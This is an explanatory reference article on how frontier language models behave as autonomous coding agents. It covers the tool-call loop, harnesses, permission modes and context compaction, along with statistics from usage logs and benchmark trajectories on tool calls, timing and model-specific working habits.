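# How frontier language models behave as autonomous coding agents: tool use, clarifying questions and long runs

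## What is a coding agent, and what can be counted in its work?

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by calling tools in a loop. The model only produces text, but a program around it runs parts of that text as commands. This lets the model read a project's files, change them, run the tests and use the output to choose its next step, until it finishes or someone stops it. People use coding agents for more than writing code. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's agent, Claude Code. Writing, fixing, testing and orchestrating code made up about 56% of those sessions. Running and configuring software made up another 17%, and the rest went to planning, exploring, data analysis and prose.

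Besides Claude Code, the well-known coding products of late 2026 include OpenAI's Codex, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. The strongest publicly available models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Most published measurements are of somewhat older models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex works, and other agents of this type work in much the same way. The user types a message. The harness, the software around the model, combines that message with standing instructions, a list of the available tools and a few facts about the computer, such as the current folder. It sends all of this to the model as one long text, the prompt. The model runs once and returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder.

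If the model requests a tool call, the harness executes it and adds the output to the end of the prompt. The model then runs again on the longer prompt, and the cycle repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call. That message is the final answer, and control goes back to the user. It may be a report of finished work or a question. The main product is usually the files the agent has changed, rather than the message.

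The user can also end the loop early by interrupting it, and a developer building on Claude Code can cap the number of round trips or the money spent. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, neither cap applies by default, so an open-ended instruction such as "improve this codebase" can keep an agent running for a long time.

### Tools, harness and settings

Claude Code has separate tools for reading, editing and creating files, for finding files by name and for searching their contents. Another tool runs shell commands, which a programmer types to operate a computer. Two more let Claude Code ask the user a question and start a subagent, a second agent that takes over part of the task and reports back.

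The shell is by far the most general of these tools. An agent can search, read and even edit files through it without using the dedicated tools, so counting calls by tool name gives little information about what the agent did. For this reason, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, classified each call by its effect (searching, reading, editing, testing and so on), regardless of the tool used.

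Harnesses differ a great deal. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source harnesses, also called scaffolds, and counted between zero and 37 tools that the model could call. Aider, which has none, leaves navigation to the user. Seven of the 13 rely mainly on the plain loop described above, while others run a fixed sequence of stages or explore several candidate solutions in a tree. Yet every harness that gives the model some autonomy lets it read, search, edit and execute code. The comparison leaves out Claude Code, one of the most widely used harnesses, because Anthropic does not publish its source.

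An agent's behavior therefore depends on more than its model. Badertdinov and Golubev use the term "agent stack" for the whole deployed system: model, harness, reasoning effort and technical settings. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much the model deliberates before and between its tool calls. Badertdinov and Golubev found that agents made more tool calls at higher effort, so a count of tool calls means little without the effort setting. With the harness unchanged, GPT-5.5 averaged 24.2 tool calls per task at medium effort and 43.4 at the highest setting they tried. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code averaged 31.3 at low effort and 54.4 at the highest setting.

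Permission settings determine which tool calls need the user's consent. In Claude Code's manual mode, the harness waits for approval before most edits and shell commands. Other modes allow file edits without approval, limit the agent to planning, or skip nearly all checks. In auto mode, a second model, a classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes two separate controls for Codex. A sandbox limits which files and networks the agent's commands can reach, and an approval policy determines when Codex must ask before going beyond those limits.

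Permission prompts and clarifying questions are different. The harness issues a permission prompt because of a rule, and the user can only allow or refuse an action the model has already chosen. The model asks a clarifying question to find out what the user wants. The two interact, though. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions.

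Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August 2026 because, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users were approving 97% of permission prompts and a quarter of interactive sessions already started with the checks bypassed. The company also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt had been swapped for a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' figure may be too low, since they were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, but the gap is wide. The new default also affects how to read older data, such as the figures in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which Anthropic collected when Claude Code still asked for approval of each action unless the user had changed the settings.

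### The context window

The model keeps no record of the task between runs except the text that the harness sends it again, and that text grows with every tool result. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded 43 developers' daily use of Claude Code and Codex. At the median, a single run of the model drew on about 119,000 tokens (word fragments) of earlier context and 875 new ones, and produced 214.

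The context window is the limit on how much text the model can take into account at once. When a session nears the limit, the harness compacts it by replacing the earlier context with a much shorter summary, and the work continues from there. Compaction happened at least once in roughly one in ten of the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected. The summary can omit details. Anthropic warns developers that instructions from early in a conversation may be lost, and advises them to put lasting rules in a project file that the harness supplies with every request.

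Subagents are another way to save space in the context window. Each has its own window, and only its final report enters the context of the agent that started it. Anyone who counts only the main agent's actions can therefore count a subagent's thirty tool calls as one.

### Session, turn and step

All measurements of this kind use three units. A step is one run of the model and the tool calls it issues. A turn is everything the agent does between a user's message and the moment it hands control back. A session is a series of turns that share one accumulated context.

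The sources use these words differently, and "turn" is the least consistent. Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code uses it for the agent's complete response to a message, including any number of tool calls. Anthropic's developer documentation uses it for a single round trip inside the loop. OpenAI uses "turn" as the glossary does, but calls a session a "thread".

| In this reference | Zhu and colleagues | OpenAI, Codex glossary | Anthropic, Claude Code glossary | Anthropic, developer documentation |
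|---|---|---|---|---|
| session | session | thread | session | session |
| turn | request | turn | turn | no fixed term |
| step | step | no fixed term | no fixed term | turn |

Tool calls are also called "actions". Badertdinov and Golubev count them under that name, and so does Anthropic in its study of expertise, where each "prompt" from the user starts a chain of actions.

### A worked example

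In this invented example, a user working on a small web shop's code writes that the test for delivery dates fails and asks the agent to fix it. The permission settings let the agent act without approval.

| Step | What the model does | Tool calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs the tests and gets one failure | 1 | 16 |
| 2 | Searches the project for the function that failed | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | Reads the source file, the test file and a settings file | 3 | 5 |
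| 4 | Edits one line of the source file | 1 | 10 |
| 5 | Runs the tests again; all pass | 1 | 15 |
| 6 | Tells the user what was wrong and stops | 0 | 5 |
| Total | | 7 | 55 |

This is one turn of six steps and seven tool calls, and the agent worked for 55 seconds. The two steps that ran the tests took more than half of that time, so the duration depends partly on the speed of the user's computer. Three of the seven calls read a file, so the reading share is 43%. Including the search, as Badertdinov and Golubev do in their "exploration share", raises the figure to 57%. Of the other three calls, two ran tests and one made a change.

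The same work took six turns, as Anthropic's developer documentation uses the term, and a cap of three turns would have stopped the agent just before the edit. In Claude Code's manual mode, the user might have had to approve three tool calls (the two test runs and the edit), although the model never asked a question.

### Averages and long tails

Few turns are like this one. Many are shorter and a few are many times longer, which a single average doesn't show. Suppose someone logs 100 turns (again invented). In 30 of them the agent answers without any tool call, in 40 it makes two calls, in 20 it makes seven, in nine it makes 30, and in one it makes 300.

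The mean is the total number of calls divided by the number of turns, which is 790 / 100, or 7.9. The median is the middle value when the turns are sorted by number of calls, which is 2. The 99th percentile is the value that 99% of turns do not exceed, which is 30. Ninety of the 100 turns are below the mean because the largest turn contains 38% of all the calls. Without that turn, the mean would fall to about 4.9, but the median would still be 2.

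So the median describes an ordinary turn, the mean is needed to estimate total work or cost, and the high percentiles describe the long runs. Real data are skewed in the same way. Zhu and colleagues put the median cost of a session at $0.61, the mean at $9.70 and the 99th percentile at $178, using the providers' list prices.

### Logs and benchmarks

Evidence about coding agents comes mostly from two places: logs of real use and benchmark runs.

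Claude Code automatically saves every message, tool use and result to a file on the user's computer, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, and Codex keeps similar logs. Zhu and colleagues collected logs of about 4,300 sessions from their own use, so their data is detailed but specific to people who build and study computer systems. Anthropic can draw on far more users, but to protect their privacy, its researchers have a model classify the sessions instead of reading them. Researchers can learn from logs what agents do over whole sessions with real users and projects, but not how two agents would compare on the same task or whether anyone kept the code afterwards.

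A benchmark instead uses a fixed set of tasks. The standard pattern comes from SWE-bench, a collection of problems from real software projects. Each task has a snapshot of the project's code, a description of a reported problem, and an isolated environment for running tests. The agent works alone, and afterwards the tests either pass or fail. The solve rate is the share of tasks on which they pass. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including every step, tool call and result. Badertdinov and Golubev analysed 143,209 trajectories from 125 agent configurations on tasks of this type.

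Benchmark trajectories let us compare agents fairly on identical tasks with a definite result, but they show little about how an agent deals with a user or a project that lasts weeks. They can also distort which tools agents choose, since one version of SWE-bench allows only shell commands.

The solve rate has its own weaknesses. *Inside the Scaffold* points out that it doesn't separate the effect of the harness from that of the model. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) adds that lenient tests can pass a change that doesn't do what the developers intended, that a model may remember a benchmark's solutions from its training, and that scores vary from run to run.

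Figures from the two kinds of evidence can look alike but measure different things. The best-known example is the time horizon, which estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time a human would need, for an agent to complete it with a given chance of success. Anthropic cautions against comparing it with the duration of turns in Claude Code. The time horizon measures task difficulty when the agent works without human involvement, while turn duration measures elapsed time, and a turn ends whenever the agent asks a question or the user interrupts.

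## How many tool calls does an agent make, and what are they for?

A coding agent makes few or no tool calls in most turns, but dozens or hundreds in a small share of them. The most detailed public figures come from TraceLab, a collection of Claude Code and Codex logs that Zhu and colleagues released in June 2026. Its 4,265 sessions date from September 2025 to June 2026 and contain 432,510 tool calls. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most used model in Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 in Codex. The researchers removed the text of messages, commands and files before release, but kept the tool names, times and token counts.

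### Calls per turn and per session

| TraceLab, June 2026 | Mean | 25th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls per step | 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Tool calls per turn | 10.8 | 0 | 2 | 30 | 113 |
| Turns per session | 9.2 | 1 | 1 | 18 | 137 |
| Tool calls per session | 101.4 | 8 | 25 | 176 | 1,438 |

The agent makes a mean of 10.8 tool calls per turn, but half of all turns contain two or fewer, and that half accounts for less than a tenth of all calls. In at least a quarter of turns, the agent answers without making any calls.

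The median session has one turn and 25 tool calls, yet the median turn has only two calls. Both can be true because single-turn sessions make up at least half of the sessions but fewer than a tenth of the turns. Most turns belong to long sessions, where many messages are probably short follow-ups that need little work.

The agents usually make one tool call per step. In about 88% of its runs, the model is responding to a tool result, and in the other 12% to a person.

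### Other users and newer data

TraceLab covers only its makers' own circle, but a much larger dataset shows similar results. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed one week of GitHub Copilot use in two code editors in June 2026, covering 3.2 million users in the United States, 13.5 million sessions and about 775 million tool calls. The mean was 7.6 calls per turn and the 90th percentile was 21. The median was somewhat higher than in TraceLab, though the paper reports it as 4 in its summary table and 3 in its text. About 20% of turns had no tool calls.

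Some Copilot turns were long because tool calls failed. In 9% of turns, the agent kept diagnosing the failures and retrying, which typically took 36 runs of the model.

The TraceLab project has since added data up to 24 July 2026. The larger collection on its website, SyFI TraceLab, has a mean of 8.9 calls per turn and a median of 1. Some of the added data come from new users, so the decline doesn't show that newer models need fewer calls for the same work. *Soei* (2026) includes a more recent log of one developer's Copilot sessions from April to October 2026, which works out at 8.8 calls per prompt.

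Agents that work on a whole task alone make far more calls. In *AgentLogs*, Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) collected 635,886 runs of agents on GitHub's servers between May 2025 and September 2026, nearly all by Copilot's cloud agent. A developer assigns a reported problem to the agent or mentions the agent in a comment, and it works until it proposes or updates a code change. These runs averaged 45.6 tool calls, about four times TraceLab's mean for a turn.

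The number of tool calls per session also varies greatly between groups of users. *RECEIPT* (2026) covers 107 Claude Code sessions by six developers of a document-review product. These sessions contain 91,469 calls, including those made by subagents, or about 855 per session, compared with a mean of 101 in TraceLab.

The number of tool calls per message also depends on what researchers count as a user's message, because harnesses send the model automatic messages, such as reminders, in the user's role. In the Claude Code sessions that *TraceDance* (2026) draws on, the agent averaged 52.4 calls per session, or 6.7 per incoming message and 9.0 per message that a person wrote.

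None of these logs of everyday work has separate counts for the newest models. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) includes Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Sol, but all its sessions were on set robotics tasks. Median session length ranged from 31 to 47 steps in Claude Code and from 22 to 28 tool calls in Codex.

### What the calls do

Zhu and colleagues report that 76% of calls in TraceLab run shell commands, 11% edit files, and 9% read or search files with dedicated tools. The rest are for starting subagents, planning and looking things up on the web. The mix depends on the product, as the table shows for the larger TraceLab collection and the two forms of Copilot.

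| Product | Most common kinds of tool call | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | shell commands 52%, reading files 21%, editing files 12% | SyFI TraceLab |
| Codex | shell commands 57%, checking on or sending input to a running command 17%, a second tool for running commands 11% | SyFI TraceLab |
| Copilot in a code editor | reading files 35%, terminal commands 17%, replacing text in files 10%, searching code 8% | Liu and colleagues |
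| Copilot cloud agent | viewing, editing and searching files 40%, shell commands 37%, setup and progress 14% | Richards and colleagues |

Copilot's agent in the editor seems to read much more than Claude Code and Codex, but much of that difference comes from how the products record reading. Claude Code and Codex often read files through the shell, so the 9% share for reading and searching is far below the true amount. *Breaking Down Bash Commands in TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) splits each command line into the separate programs it ran. Claude Code relied on grep, which searches text, and on head and tail, which print the beginning or end of a file. Codex more often used sed, which can print selected lines, and the search program rg. Git, which manages versions of code, accounted for 3.6% of the programs in Claude Code and 5.9% in Codex. Python accounted for 3.7% and about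 10%, respectively.

Tool-call totals are hard to compare between agents because one shell call can run several programs. In the larger collection, SyFI TraceLab gives 6.4 tool calls per turn for Claude Code and 11.9 for Codex. But Claude Code tended to chain several small commands into one line and ran 5.62 programs per shell call on average, while Codex issued them separately and ran 1.53. Dividing the programs by the number of turns gives about 19 per turn for Claude Code and 11 for Codex, which reverses the order.

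Both counts are imperfect measures of work. A quarter of the programs run in Claude Code were echo, which only prints text, and the agent mostly used it to label its output. The Codex figure leaves out anything the agent ran through its second execution tool. Codex also moves a running command to the background after about one second, so the agent has to make extra calls to check whether the command has finished.

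### Where the time goes

A few slow tool calls take up most of the time agents spend in tools. In the original TraceLab data, calls longer than a minute were 4% of the total but used 85% of the tool time. About 61% of calls took less than a second, and together they used only about 1% of the time. Calls longer than a minute took a larger share of tool time in Claude Code (92%) than in Codex (61%).

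Many of the slow calls run programs. Among shell calls that ran a single program, Python took more than half of the total time in Claude Code and 36% in Codex. However, much of the recorded tool time is spent waiting for a person. Claude Code uses tool calls to ask questions and present plans for approval, and the recorded time includes the wait for the user's response. According to SyFI TraceLab, questions took about 664 hours and plan approvals 239, together 29% of all tool time across both products in the larger collection. The 672 plan approvals averaged 21 minutes each.

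A whole turn is usually short. Zhu and colleagues measured a median of 38 seconds, a mean of 4.3 minutes and a 99th percentile of nearly 44 minutes. Tools took about 60% of this time and the model about 41%, with some overlap. The Copilot figures are close, with a median of 63 seconds. In both datasets, 90% of turns finished within about six and a half minutes.

In TraceLab, waiting for the user between turns took up 92% of total session time, while the model generated text for 3.3% and tools ran for 4.8%. The 92% includes nights and weekends, because people leave sessions open for hours or days. Capping each wait at one hour lowers the share to 64%. The median wait before a new message was 1.4 minutes, and at least half of the sessions had no such waits because they consisted of a single turn.

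Other data confirm that agents spend much of a session idle. Liu and colleagues found that waiting for the user took up 80% of the median Copilot session with more than one turn. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) reports that 35,037 sessions from one day of another coding agent's use were also idle for far longer than they were active.

Only the longer sessions fill the context window and need compaction. Zhu and colleagues had no direct record of compaction, so they inferred it from sudden drops of at least 64,000 tokens near a session's largest context size, followed by slow regrowth. They found at least one compaction in 18.4% of Codex sessions and 4.5% of Claude Code sessions, which fits with Codex's smaller context window. Sessions with any compaction had 3.7 on average, and 86.5% of compactions happened in the middle of a turn, while the agent was working. In the Copilot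 data, the 7.8% of sessions with compaction contained 39% of all tool calls.

### How the count varies with the user

The number of calls also depends on how people use the agent. Liu and colleagues sorted Copilot users into five groups by their habits. The largest group, 42% of users, mostly had the agent read and search code, with a median of 4.8 tool calls per turn. Another 9% gave it long, complex jobs, with a median of 20 calls per turn. About 8% only asked questions and triggered no tool calls.

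Anthropic studied this variation more closely in its research on expertise, using Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A prompt led to around ten actions on average, close to TraceLab's mean, and sometimes to more than 100. Non-interactive use, such as automated scripts that run the agent, is a substantial part of all activity but is not included in the sample.

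To find out who makes the decisions in each session, the researchers had a model list the meaningful ones and attribute each to the user or to Claude. The model separated planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as done, from execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions.

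Claude took more actions per prompt when it made more of the decisions. It took about eight actions per turn in sessions where the user made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 where Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. It isn't clear which causes which. Delegating planning may lead to longer chains of work, but longer chains also contain more decisions for the classifier to attribute to Claude.

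A model also rated the user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precise the instructions were, what the user asked Claude to verify, and whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. The rating is for expertise in the task, not programming skill in general, so an accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if they know exactly which rules a script for their accounts must follow.

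In novice sessions, a prompt typically led to about five actions and 600 words of output, and in expert sessions to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Part of this gap arises because experts bring different work to the agent. When the researchers controlled for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions. That compounds to about 41% more actions over the four steps from novice to expert, compared with 140% more in the raw figures. The remaining difference may still partly reflect how the instructions are written, since a detailed request both looks expert and gives the agent more to do.

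These ratings are hard to verify. Anthropic could check simpler labels against automatic records, and over 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did show code changes. No such record exists for expertise or for who made a decision. The classifiers agreed with a stronger model on most sessions, but two models can make the same mistakes. Anthropic says the sessions may also be too long and complex for human labels to settle whether the ratings are accurate.

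Sessions also succeeded more often when the user had more expertise. Anthropic counted a success as verified if a classifier judged that the user had achieved their goal and found firm evidence for it, such as passing tests, saved code changes or the user's explicit confirmation. After adjustment for the type of task and user, 15% of novice sessions met this standard, compared with 28% to 33% of sessions rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code in 19% of cases and other users in 5% to 7%. Some of the difference in verified success could come from experts being more likely to confirm that a result is right, since explicit confirmation counts as evidence.

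## Do agents that solve the same tasks work in the same way?

Logs of real use can't be used to separate an agent's habits from the demands of its tasks. Badertdinov and Golubev instead compared agents on benchmark tasks and found that two agents with almost the same solve rate nearly always work in measurably different ways. Their 143,209 trajectories come from SWE-rebench, a collection of recent problems from open-source projects. It has 860 Python tasks from 413 projects and a separate set of 111 tasks in five programming languages. For the closest comparisons, they used 110 Python tasks from March to May 2026, usually with five runs per task.

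### Sorting tool calls by what they do

Badertdinov and Golubev wrote a parser that uses fixed rules to classify tool calls by their effect. It puts each call in one of ten categories: exploring the project, searching it, reading a file, changing a file, running tests, inspecting the changes made so far, building or installing packages, other operations, no operation on the project, and unknown. For calls that read or change files, it also records whether the file is a test, whether a change creates, edits or deletes something, and whether a read continues an earlier one.

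The parser was tested on 500 calls that were not used to develop it. Six language models labelled each call, and a label counted as correct if at least five of them agreed on it. The parser matched 82.4% of these labels for the operation and 96.6% for the type of read, but only 77.0% for the role of the file and 68.8% for the type of change. Figures that depend on which files an agent changed are therefore the least reliable. No person labelled the calls, so the test would miss any mistake that the models share.

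The comparison uses six measures of each run.

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Actions | all attempted tool calls except the final submission, including malformed and rejected ones |
| Exploration share | the share of executed calls that explore, search or read |
| Writes outside tests | changes to files other than tests, with no sign of failure |
| Test runs | how often the agent ran the project's tests, which can be more than once per call |
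| Repeated failures | failed calls that repeat the failed call just before them |
| Unproductive tail | calls after the last successful write or passing test, whichever came later |

### Pairs with the same solve rate

Badertdinov and Golubev found 60 pairs of agents that used different models in the same harness and had solve rates within one percentage point of each other on at least 50 shared tasks. The median gap in solve rate was 0.4 points. For each measure, they averaged the difference between the two agents across the shared tasks, then recalculated that average on many random resamples of those tasks to see how much it depended on the choice of tasks. They counted a pair as different on a measure if the middle 95% of the resampled averages did not include zero.

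Some differences will appear by chance, because an agent never works in exactly the same way twice. To measure how large these chance differences are, Badertdinov and Golubev compared each agent with itself. They took four of its five runs on each task, split them at random into two halves, and treated the halves as if they came from two different agents. They repeated this 100 times for each agent in the 60 pairs.

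| Measures that differ | An agent compared with itself | Two agents with the same solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 30.5% | 100% |
| At least two | 6.4% | 100% |
| At least three | 0.78% | 96.7% |

A difference on one measure means little, because almost a third of comparisons between an agent and itself also show one. But 58 of the 60 pairs differed on three or more measures, which almost never happened in the control. The differences are therefore consistent, but they may be small, because a test over many tasks can detect even a small gap.

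Two agents can also reach the same solve rate by solving different tasks. One might then make more calls only because it struggled on tasks the other solved. Badertdinov and Golubev therefore looked at three tasks that both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved in all five runs with the same simple harness.

| Project | Tool calls, Opus 5 | Tool calls, GPT-5.6 Sol | Test runs, Opus 5 | Test runs, GPT-5.6 Sol |
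|---|---|---|---|---|
| pypsa | 62.4 | 15.0 | 12.4 | 3.4 |
| ytmusicapi | 67.2 | 11.6 | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| lsdb | 69.8 | 20.2 | 9.2 | 3.6 |

On pypsa, GPT-5.6 Sol made all its edits with short Python scripts, while Opus 5 made about half of its edits by writing text into files from the shell. On ytmusicapi, Opus 5 ran narrow searches and cut off the output after 20 lines, while GPT-5.6 Sol printed 800 lines of a file in one call. After its last edit on lsdb, Opus 5 ran the relevant tests, then the project's full test suite, and then listed the files it had changed. GPT-5.6 Sol ran one set of relevant tests and stopped. These examples are hand-picked, but they show that the two agents can work very differently even when both reliably succeed.

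### Recognising an agent from its habits

If these habits are stable, we should be able to recognise an agent by them on unfamiliar projects. Badertdinov and Golubev tested this with a profile of eight numbers for each agent stack. Four describe how much the agent explores, reads, writes and tests. The other four describe how evenly it spreads its calls over the types of operation, how often it switches between them, whether it inspects its changes after the last edit, and whether it stops without a passing test. The profile leaves out solve rates, total calls, token counts and tool names.

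They split the 413 Python projects into two halves and calculated a profile for each of 111 stacks in each half. They then matched every profile to the most similar one in the other half. The match belonged to the same stack in 85.1% of cases, compared with 0.9% by chance, and the right stack was among the three most similar in 96.8%. The rate was 85.5% among the 107 stacks that shared a harness, so the harness doesn't explain the result.

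However, the mix of tasks may explain part of it, because the stacks did not all attempt the same ones. If one stack happened to get tasks that need a lot of testing, both halves of its record would show a lot of testing, regardless of its habits. Badertdinov and Golubev therefore do not claim to have found a signature that is independent of the task.

Their test across programming languages largely avoids this problem, because each of its 16 stacks attempted the same 111 tasks five times. They built a profile of each stack from tasks in three languages and used it to identify the same stack in the other two. This succeeded in 90.3% of cases, compared with 6.25% by chance, but in only 56.3% for the least favourable split of the languages. Using only the shares of different operations still gave 87.5%. The profiles therefore capture an agent's mix of basic operations but little of its strategy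 for solving problems.

Two other studies also suggest that task mix is not the main explanation. Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, trained a classifier to recognise ten older agents from their sequences of actions on SWE-bench. The classifier was right 85.7% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance, and its accuracy fell by less than one percentage point when it was tested only on tasks absent from the training data.

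In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave identical tasks to 24 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to find a way to detect a provider that secretly substitutes one model for another. In one small task, the agent fixes a bug and decides whether to test the fix. In another, the first test run fails because of a temporary error. In a third, a test contradicts the written specification. Each task has a second version without the complication or, for the bug fix, with an explicit instruction to run the tests.

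From the six resulting trajectories, their program identified the right model in 91.4% to 98.9% of cases, depending on the harness. It was less reliable at detecting models missing from its reference set, with a balanced accuracy of about 80%. The reference and test runs used the same tasks, so the result shows that behaviour is repeatable, but not that it carries over to new tasks. The program used features of what the agents wrote as well as what they did.

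Both the model and the harness affect how an agent works. Wang and colleagues needed separate reference data for each harness. Oderinwale measured the distance between agents' mixes of actions on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Running the same model in two harnesses gave a distance of 0.533, about the same as the 0.518 between generations of one model family.

### Why the number of calls does not measure work

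Opus 5 made nearly four times as many tool calls as GPT-5.6 Sol across the 110 shared tasks. The table shows how the number of tool calls and some habits changed over successive models in the same simple harness, which offers mainly a shell.

| | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls per task | 47.2 | 42.8 | 33.2 | 47.6 | 24.4 | 24.2 | 12.8 |
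| Share of calls that read files | 32.3% | 28.4% | 25.8% | 27.8% | 29.2% | 26.4% | 30.3% |
| Share that change files | 12.7% | 15.9% | 16.1% | 12.9% | 14.9% | 15.8% | 12.3% |
| Share that inspect changes | 4.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 11.4% |
| Reads that print selected lines with sed | 6.9% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 57.7% | 53.6% | 87.4% | 76.4% |
| Edits made by Python scripts | 0.3% | 4.6% | 4.3% | 7.7% | 55.1% | 69.0% | 72.1% |
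| Test runs with shortened output | 22.7% | 71.7% | 96.2% | 99.8% | 97.6% | 100% | 99.4% |

The call counts of the two families are not directly comparable, because the Claude models ran at high reasoning effort and the GPT models at medium, and higher effort leads to more calls. Even the same setting may not produce the same amount of deliberation in both companies' models.

A single call can also do several things, as the shell commands in real-use logs showed. For example, one Python script can open a file, replace text in several places and save the result. GPT-5.6 Sol's runs on ytmusicapi averaged only 11.6 tool calls but 14.6 operations, not counting edits: 4.6 for exploring and reading, 4.6 test runs and 5.4 inspections of changes.

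The amount of text per call varies too. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), agents tried to reproduce the results of social-science papers. GPT-5.4 in the harness OpenCode made more than twice as many calls as the other setups, but weighting each call by the amount of text in it changed the comparison greatly.

Newer models do not always make fewer calls. The Claude figure fell from 47.2 to 33.2 over three models, then rose to 47.6 with Opus 5. Claude models show a clearer trend towards smaller outputs. From Opus 4.7 on, they usually printed selected lines instead of whole files, and by Opus 5 nearly all test runs used a setting that shortens the report. Both habits save space in the context window without changing the number of calls.

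### Where the extra calls go at higher effort

Agents make more tool calls at higher reasoning effort, as the earlier figures for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 showed. Badertdinov and Golubev examined what Opus 4.8 used the extra calls for in Claude Code, running each task twice at each effort level.

| Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, per run | Low effort | Medium effort | Highest effort tested |
|---|---|---|---|
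| Tool calls | 31.3 | 35.5 | 54.4 |
| Exploring, searching and reading | 14.4 | 17.8 | 27.1 |
| Changes to files | 5.4 | 6.1 | 8.3 |
| Test runs | 4.7 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| Switches between types of operation | 19.0 | 23.0 | 34.5 |
| Calls in the unproductive tail | 6.1 | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| Runs that inspect changes after the last edit | 12.7% | 24.1% | 66.8% |

Exploring and reading account for 55% of the 23 additional calls. The agent ran tests only slightly more often, and that increase could be due to chance. But it reviewed its finished changes in about one in eight runs at low effort and two in three at the highest setting.

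The unproductive tail did not grow, so the agent wasn't simply carrying on for longer after it had finished. But the tail covers only the end of a run, so its length doesn't measure whether the extra reading earlier was useful.

Other studies also find that agents check their work more at higher effort settings. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) compared the text in agents' trajectories at low and high effort, and the share spent evaluating their work changed the most. At high effort, agents were also more likely to look for existing answers, but neither change reliably improved the results.

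*How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) classified the models' reasoning separately from their visible actions. At higher effort, a model could spend a smaller share of its reasoning on drawing conclusions from information it already had, and more on finding new information, interpreting tool results, verifying work and recovering from problems. This fits with the rise in tool calls, since much of the additional reasoning is about what the tools return.

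The increase is steadier on some tasks than on others. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) ran Opus 5 at five effort levels on two tasks. When building a business-software system, the agent took nine steps at low effort and 18 at medium, and the number kept rising at each higher level. When building a computer-aided design program, the number of steps went up and down between levels, although the highest setting cost 2.3 times as much as the lowest. The agent got full marks on both tasks at every level, so they were too easy to show whether the extra effort helps.

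### How the harness changes reading and editing

The same model reads and edits files quite differently when it has different tools. The table compares the simple harness with the products built for each model.

| | Opus 4.7, simple harness | Opus 4.7, Claude Code | GPT-5.5, simple harness | GPT-5.5, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits with a dedicated tool | 37.0% | 92.4% | 0.5% | 30.9% |
| Edits by writing text from the shell | 24.4% | 5.4% | 14.9% | 7.1% |
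| Edits by Python script | 4.6% | 0.2% | 69.0% | 54.6% |
| Reads with a dedicated tool | 5.5% | 90.5% | 0% | 0% |

Opus 4.7 switched almost completely to Claude Code's own tools for reading and editing. GPT-5.5 used Codex's editing tool for about 30% of its edits but still made most edits with Python scripts, as it had in the simple harness.

The total number of calls can also change. Opus 4.8 at high effort made 33.2 calls per task in the simple harness and 39.8 in Claude Code. The tools may not be the only reason, because harnesses also differ in their instructions and how they manage context.

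### An experiment with six tool designs

In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) gave agents six sets of tools that allow essentially the same actions but present them differently, to isolate the effect of the tools. They ran three models (Qwen3-Coder 30B, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) ten times on each of 65 tasks with each set of tools, producing 11,700 trajectories. For any one model, solve rates were similar across the six designs, but the ways of working differed.

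| Design | What the model can use | How it used the special tools |
|---|---|---|
| Shell only | shell commands | no special tools |
| Small tools | the shell, plus tools to search, view, replace text and create files | often and throughout the run, slightly less near the end |
| Plain-language search | the shell, plus a search tool that accepts ordinary sentences | seldom, mostly near the start |
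| Python only | blocks of Python code | constantly, throughout the run |
| Hypothesis tracker | the shell, plus a tool for recording a hypothesis and its status | fewer than five times in most runs, near the start and end |
| Scratchpad | the shell, plus a tool for writing down thoughts | fewer than ten times in most runs of Kimi K2.5 and Sonnet 4.5 |

The models thus often used tools that do the basic work but rarely used tools for organising their thinking. They used the small tools slightly less near the end of a run, probably because they returned to the shell to run tests.

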